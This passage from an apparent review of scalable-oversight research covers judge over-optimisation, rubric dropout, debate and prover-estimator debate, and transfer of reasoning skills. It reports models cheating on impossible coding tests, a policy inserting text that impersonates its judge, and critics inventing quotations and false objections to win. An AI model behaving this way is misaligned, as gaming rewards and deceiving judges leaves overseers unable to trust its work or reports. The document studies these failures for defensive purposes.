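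A further experiment showed why the new feedback mattered. Ye and Benton took judges from different stages of a story run and used each to train a new policy from the beginning. At the start of training, the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. But the judge that had seen only the original model's stories didn't recover the full gap, while judges that had also learned from later stories did. A judge's accuracy on the starting model's work can be a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

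### Why scores alone made a weaker judge

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores for stories, without the written feedback. This judge had as much training data as the most successful fine-tuned judge, but the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Each update made the judge's scores agree with the expert's again, but they soon diverged with further training.

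A likely reason is that a score doesn't show what the expert liked or disliked. A story's score of 62 out of 100 could reflect a confusing ending or a string of clichés. If weaker stories also happen to be shorter, the judge may learn to reward length, and the policy will exploit this. A written assessment that criticises the ending makes this mistake less likely. In line with this explanation, judges trained on the written feedback alone did as well as judges trained on both the feedback and the scores.

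But the comparison doesn't prove why the judge trained on scores was easier to exploit. That judge also gave its score directly, without first writing an assessment. The cause may be that it lacked the expert's reasons during training, that it couldn't reason about each story before scoring it, or both. Training a judge to write an assessment but rewarding it only for matching the expert's score would help to separate these causes. Ye and Benton tested the score-only method just on stories, so it might do better on research plans.

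### What a model in place of the expert leaves open

Even a PGR of 100% doesn't show that the research plans would work, because Claude's grades define the ceiling. Opus 4.5 gave 50 points to a plan it judged a median alignment researcher might write and 100 to one worthy of a world-class researcher. The 18-point gain is therefore a rise in the model's grades, and the study didn't carry out any of the plans.

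Human experts might also be harder to imitate than Opus. Opus can write thousands of detailed assessments in the same format, while people get tired, disagree and often don't state their reasons. Haiku and Opus are both Claude models, so Opus's judgements may have been unusually easy for Haiku to learn. The story results are some evidence against this, because Qwen comes from a different company and still recovered most or all of the gap.

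The amount of feedback would also remain a problem. A tenth of the grades that direct training needed is still roughly 10,000. If a specialist spent half an hour grading each plan, that would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

The expert was always more capable than the policy, so the experiments provide no evidence about policies that make mistakes the expert can't recognise. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice on each task, but the differences between methods were larger than the variation between repeated runs.

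### Training on part of the rubric

Rubrics can lead to the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, a study led from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection that produced Li and colleagues' large HealthBench gains. During training, GPT-4o mini marked the answers against the rubrics' criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each marked the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions that weren't in the training data. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it was too expensive to mark every answer in training.

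The scores from Sonnet and GPT-4o mini both rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then fell while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. By step 600, GPT-4o mini marked 89.5% of the science criteria as met and Sonnet marked 46.0%. Many of the late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which could satisfy criteria about structure while adding little content.

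A constant difference in strictness between the two judges couldn't produce this pattern, because a judge that always scored answers 20 points lower would still show a rising score. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet might mark some styles more harshly, so the policy's change of style could have lowered its score. The repetitive answers make a real decline in quality more plausible.

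One remedy is to leave out some criteria at random, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as a tidy summary that makes any answer look "well organised", then earns a reward only some of the time. All the answers to a question in the same step are graded on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

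For example, suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Training therefore gets a more consistent signal for answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains the results.

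The table gives Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun:

| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
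| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter science model trained on all the criteria scored 67.5 at its peak, well above the later averages with dropout. A developer who could identify the peak would do better to stop there, but finding it requires regular checks by a stronger judge. Dropout is most useful when those checks are too expensive or too infrequent. Too much dropout can also lower the score. In the medical experiment with the largest model, a rate of about 60% gave a slightly lower score than using every criterion.

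Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so a trick can still earn reward when one version is removed. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in six comparisons.

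Those gains are uncertain because every setting had only one training run except the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had two runs with each method. In the runs used for the comparison, removing groups scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout scored 23.1. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. The benefit of ordinary dropout is better supported because it appeared in both subjects, although some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

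A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important aspects of quality, as with the padded ibuprofen answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three leading models as judges to compare policies. Even strong judges that followed the rubric sometimes preferred answers that judges without a rubric rated as worse overall. The trained policies got better at including the required items, but their answers became less accurate, concise and relevant.

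Judging also gets harder as training improves the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace over-optimisation to rewards that can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones. The starting model rarely produces excellent answers, so a developer may have few examples to teach the judge the difference.

### Letting a program check what it can

Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried to leave the policy fewer grading mistakes to exploit. They trained a model to answer questions about images, charts and documents. Some criteria in such a task have exact answers while others need judgement, so the system chooses a grading method for each criterion instead of using one for the whole task.

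Suppose the question asks for the time on a clock in an image. A language model extracts the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model isn't shown the correct time, so it can't fill it in when the policy has left it out. For criteria that need judgement, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference, a judge reads the text but doesn't see the image. If it did, it might work out the answer from the image and give credit for something the policy never said.

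The system also gives no reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. In the earlier ibuprofen example, an answer that left out the bleeding warning could still earn 4/9 for its other advice. Under this rule, it would earn zero if the warning were marked essential. This prevents a policy from making up for a serious omission with minor points, as long as someone has identified the essential criteria correctly.

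The starting model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Across three sets of training questions, rewards that checked only final answers raised this average to between 76.4 and 77.4, and the new method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, a modest advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, Yu and colleagues chose the saved version of the model with the best average on those same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

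A test of the judge itself is more informative. The researchers wrote 1,000 faulty answers, some of them incomplete, irrelevant or plausible but wrong, and others designed specifically to fool the judge. They then counted how often the judge gave credit it shouldn't have:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrongly credited: no final answer | Wrongly credited: designed to fool it |
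|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge can see the correct answers | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No checks by a program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

All three versions of the judge were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, with the one without program checks slightly ahead. A developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary answers might pick a judge that is easier to exploit. Testing a judge on deliberately misleading answers therefore better predicts how it will perform as a reward, although the policy may still find tricks that the testers didn't think of.

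The full method still gave credit to 18% of the answers designed to fool it. The program's comparison is exact, but a language model first has to extract the value being compared, and it can make mistakes. The method is also best suited to tasks with many exact answers. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data. Research plans and stories have far fewer such criteria, so most of their reward would still come from the judge. The rubrics also came from leading AI models, and training did not improve them.

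### When the reward is a test

Rewards that a program computes can also stop being useful. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on whether the final answer was correct often improved on the benchmarks early, then levelled off or got worse. The researchers call this overfitting, which can happen without cheating.

Coding models sometimes cheat the tests directly. The 45% rate already mentioned for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's test on impossible programming tasks, which the company also repeats after telling the model not to cheat. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results from the safety report that Anthropic published with the model:

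| Model | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default, but far less often when told not to. It could evidently avoid much of the cheating, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its default rate. This fits Greenblatt's experience with earlier models, which often admitted to skipping parts of a task when he asked them directly. Training may have taught these models that passing a test matters more than solving the problem, unless someone says otherwise. But the figures describe finished models, so we can't tell from them which part of training produced the behaviour.

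The differences between models may also be less precise than they look. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, a rate of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so all five models could have the same true default rate. Opus 4.7's drop from 45% to 12.5% would still be unlikely to happen by chance.

The instruction doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, also gives results for impossible tasks that involve using a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these tasks without the instruction and 3.8% with it, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the instruction.

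## Whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger work

Ye and Benton could correct their judge with a more capable expert, but a developer training its best model has no such expert. The judge has to be an older or smaller model, or a person who couldn't have done the work alone. Recursive reward modelling, critique and debate make up for this with help from other models, and sometimes from the policy itself. Those models are also trained with rewards, so the methods work only if honest help is rewarded more than misleading help.

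### Rewarding models that help the judge

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains helper models before it trains the policy. Suppose a policy writes literature reviews, and its supervisor has no time to read the 200 papers behind each one. She first trains a model to find the passage that a citation relies on, because she can check one passage in a minute. With that model's help, she trains another to list claims that the cited passages don't support. She then uses both to rate whole reviews, and a reward model trained on her ratings supplies the policy's reward. Training rewards each helper only for its own narrow task, so it doesn't reward a helper for making a review look good or bad. But if she overlooks a kind of mistake in one helper, that mistake carries over into every later stage.

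A critic looks for flaws in the policy's work, and its reward can depend on how many flaws the judge confirms. A critic rewarded this way does best by reporting whatever flaws the judge will accept, whether or not they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so critics won't necessarily keep up as models improve.

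In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model answers a question, another argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so if the critic invents a flaw, the model that answered is rewarded for showing that the flaw isn't real. A model that gives a false answer has to support it with more false claims, and the critic needs to refute only one that the judge can check. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, training should teach both models to be honest.

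### Narrowing a long argument to one step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. Suppose the change has 4,000 lines, and the critic claims that one function returns the wrong delivery date for orders placed on 29 February. The author traces the function through that input and argues that the date is right. The critic accepts every step except a call to a date library, which it says doesn't behave as the author claims. The author quotes the library's documentation. The critic answers that the documentation describes version 3, while the company's servers run version 2.

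The judge now only has to look up a version number. It doesn't need to read the rest of the code or understand the function, because the debaters have agreed on everything else that affects the date.

Debaters can narrow any long calculation in the same way. The author states what the calculation had produced by the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. Halving a million-step calculation 20 times leaves a single step. Irving and colleagues proved that, with debates of this general kind, a judge with limited computing power can decide problems much harder than it could solve alone. But their proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always tell which half contains the mistake.

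### Errors that neither side can find

When debaters are realistic, a dishonest one can split an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments.

Suppose the author claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The author divides the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. The author then divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones. After six guesses, the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of still being in the right interval, and it needs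 about 300 guesses to reach a single number.

A judge will therefore reward complicated false arguments if it requires the critic to find the flaw, and reject complicated true ones if it accepts "there must be a flaw somewhere." An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids this problem by making the author write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For the change to the program, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, so narrowing would save much less work.

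### Betting on the size of the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in June 2025, doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The last bet pays:

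Alice's reward = direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". The outcome is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's estimates for the next set of subclaims replaces the person's verdict, so Alice gains when his estimates contradict each other. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error can recover her earlier losses.

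In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either. If she picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. If the number were prime, the same bet would earn her 0.1 every time. Alice also gets a reward at the start that depends on how likely Bob thinks her main answer is to be true. Because Bob can run the quick test, a false claim that the number is prime earns her almost nothing.

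Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that holds her average reward to at most about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's strategy needs only a limited number of calls to Alice's own abilities. Lying therefore reduces her reward, and when neither side can do much better by changing strategy, she answers almost every question correctly.

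The first result assumes that Alice can break her argument into subclaims that she can answer, and that the argument is stable. A number, ρ, measures this stability: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof with 40 necessary steps, one wrong step is enough to make the proof fail, so ρ is 40. A dishonest Bob could give each step a 97.5% chance of being right, which leaves Alice little to gain by betting against him, and still maintain that the proof as a whole fails.

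Stability also affects how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims in each of six rounds, a critic that guesses in an ordinary debate catches a lie about once in a million debates. With ρ equal to 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁶ (about 4,000) debates to give a useful signal, ignoring constant factors. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. They suggest that a program could check mathematical subclaims, so that debate is used only for less precise evidence.

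The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers. A developer couldn't run it and would have to find Bob through training instead. The upper bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision fixes by redefining stability.

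In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. Elasky and colleagues note that, besides a trustworthy reward, this argument requires training to converge and the models to explore enough possible strategies.

### What happens when models debate

Early experiments mostly used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many of these studies, that answer was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Debate helped in that experiment. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak model judges on mathematics,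 code and logic the same year, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Supplying missing evidence is a different problem from helping a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate by playing against themselves. Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. However, the debaters again argued about stories the judge could see only in quotations.

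Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

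| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer alone solves | Judge alone solves | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
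| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. A larger lead in problem-solving didn't guarantee a benefit. Debate didn't help with Qwen3.5-35B, which led its judge by 13 points, but it did help with Qwen3.5-122B, which led by less than 9 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two critic-judge pairs where debate failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

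Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so these debates gained little from the repeated narrowing that the theory relies on. This may be because a bug or a wrong puzzle answer is often easy to confirm once someone points it out.

In the three successful pairs, debate cut judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 points and left their rejection rate for correct ones about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider reducing wrong approvals more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But with GRPO, withholding the reward can put a right answer below its group's average, and training then makes that answer less likely.

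A wider gap between judge and policy makes supervision harder. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 with four games, including debate and finding hidden backdoors in code. They considered nested oversight, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but that success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger. A chain of supervisors works only if every link works, so if each of five links worked 90% of the time, independently, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time.

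### Training on the result of a debate

Until recently, most debate experiments measured only how well the judge did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate as the reward for training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

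The same model played both roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it read the solution and wrote a critique. The critique had a word limit of between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles.

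| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain was only two points at the peak, but it grew afterward. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the policy stayed close to its best performance. This stability matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

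Training didn't make Bob, the critic, honest. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward rose whenever the judge rejected one. He conceded often early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out skipped steps, which was useful, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which usually failed to win a majority of the votes. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A limit of 150 words may be enough to explain an error in algebra, but a reviewer might need several pages to explain what is wrong with an experiment.

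The main experiment tested only a small gap in ability between the judge and the policy. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, and the policy ended up solving about three quarters. To make the judge depend more on the debate, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critique helped this weakened judge, and adding a reply from Alice helped more, bringing the policy's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge and one critique. The reward improved the policy's mathematics but didn't teach either side to argue well. Bob often invented quotations, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations.

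Letting the judge choose between two solutions didn't replace the critic. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than one that scored solutions one at a time. Comparing answers had helped in Whitehouse and colleagues' experiment with everyday prompts. Mathematics may differ because the better-presented answer can still be wrong.

These results come from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the advantage of debate look more certain than it is.

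Wells, Velja and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they trained debaters on mathematics in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy. The policy could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens.

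The two teams agree that debate can improve answers, and that critics will exploit the judge if they can. It is less clear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic raised accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, however, an untrained critic was no better than none. One possible reason is that a policy learns to answer a fixed critic's objections over many training steps, but not by only picking the best of several attempts.

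### Judges who don't change their minds

A critic can classify a solution correctly and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for Bob to learn from.

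Debate may correct human judges more easily than weak model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches this conclusion, which suggests that experiments with weak model judges could underestimate how much debate can help human ones.

Recchia and colleagues found simpler methods less promising. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on the questions it got wrong.

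In a second study, people researched the model's longer answers online, and some also received its guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model otherwise. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but becomes less useful as models improve. A fair test of oversight therefore has to compare it with simply accepting the model's answer.

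### Questions that don't divide into checkable parts

The debate about the date library ended with a fact the judge could look up. Bowkis and colleagues object that research questions often divide into parts that still need judgement. For example, an assessment of whether a new model is scheming might depend on an experiment with a different model that researchers deliberately made misaligned. A debate could narrow the disagreement to whether that experiment is relevant, but experts might still disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

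How much a judge's errors matter depends on the oversight method. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent subclaims to be true, and people judge each one correctly 90% of the time. If they judge all ten separately, they get every one right only 35% of the time. In a debate they need to judge only one subclaim, but they rely on the debaters to find the one that decides the question.

Their other objection is that people could judge every part correctly and still combine the parts wrongly. In an ordinary debate, the conclusion follows logically if all the subclaims are true. But in a safety assessment, each finding may be wrong, and findings that share an assumption can be wrong together, like the ten papers in the earlier example. People can judge each finding correctly and still not know how closely the findings are connected.

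Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because Bob can say which subclaims are likely to fail together. But he has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and thirty have about a billion, while a safety assessment could draw on hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number by having an AI agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies. This would make the evidence easier to review but also reward the agent for preserving any mistakes in the original conclusions.

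### Why a year of work brought little progress

Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't improve its judgments. For example, a person may recognise a good joke at once, and an hour of analysis may not make their judgment more accurate.

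Another possible explanation is that labelled tasks are the ones where judges need the least help, since a task is more likely to have labels if people can judge it quickly. Elasky and colleagues' results also suggest that the critic may have been no better than the judge at recognising good answers. A stronger model can write a better research plan without being better at telling which of two plans will succeed.

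Errors in the labels could also have hidden some of the progress. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the labels are right 80% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, a judge that is right 75% of the time will agree with 65% of the labels, and a perfect judge will agree with 80%. A real improvement of 25 points would look like 15, and a small improvement could be impossible to distinguish from noise.

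Researchers could test these explanations by giving the judge more time to reason, comparing its accuracy with the critic's, and having specialists recheck a sample of the labels. If more reasoning doesn't help and the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the tasks were a poor test of oversight, and the lack of progress is weak evidence about research questions where careful analysis does help. If the critic is more accurate and the judge still doesn't improve, the problem is conveying the critic's information to the judge, as it was when Bob tried to persuade the judge of the truth.

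## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Good judges for fuzzy tasks are hard to build, so developers might hope to do without them. Amodei expects skill from checkable tasks to carry over to fuzzy ones, but several things could carry over. A model that practises mathematics might pick up habits of reasoning, such as rechecking a step before going on. It might learn good judgement, such as how to tell which of two essays makes the better case. Or it might become more honest about its own work, including the parts it skipped. Any of these could carry over without the others, and most experiments have tested only the first.

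### From mathematics to other questions with right answers

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose in other subjects, from 42.6% to 57.7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming benchmark. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. A copy of the base model trained to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems did almost as well in mathematics, but its average on those four tests fell to 21.1%.

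The largest gain was on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. But the copies trained by imitation scored slightly higher, so the gain doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The starting model may also have been better at planning than it could show in the format the test required. All twelve tests have right answers, and none involves writing an essay or giving advice.

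Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models on each of six domains, using 3,000 examples per domain. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance in the other three improved much less unless the model was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the first three benefit because they are so common in the pre-training data that training in other domains can bring out abilities the model already has.

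Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, which supports Amodei's case for breadth. Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on the whole collection, but the results give only mixed evidence of skill beyond those domains. On two benchmarks outside the six, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below a model trained mostly on science and mathematics questions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 points above the models it was compared with on one benchmark and matched them on the other.

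Skill learned from harder problems can also carry over less well. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems for training, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at subjects that depend more on interpretation. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either lowered scores on medical, legal and financial questions. They also compared 18 published models with the versions they were trained from. The published models averaged 2.9 points higher on the kinds of task they were trained on and 3.2 points lower on others, with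 wide variation between models.

These results differ from Huan and colleagues' partly because of the starting model. Almost any reinforcement learning may improve a base model's scores on many tests, and Hu and colleagues' small model had less of this improvement left to gain. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, training on mathematics raised scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in the other domains. Some of their tests may also measure whether a model follows the answer format more than what it knows. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, one Llama model scored only 3.3% before financial training and 1.3% after it.

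### From mathematics to conversation and writing

The most direct test of transfer to open-ended requests comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the reward. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from a reward model trained on human preferences. Another language model judged the answers on the two conversation benchmarks:

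| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
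| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

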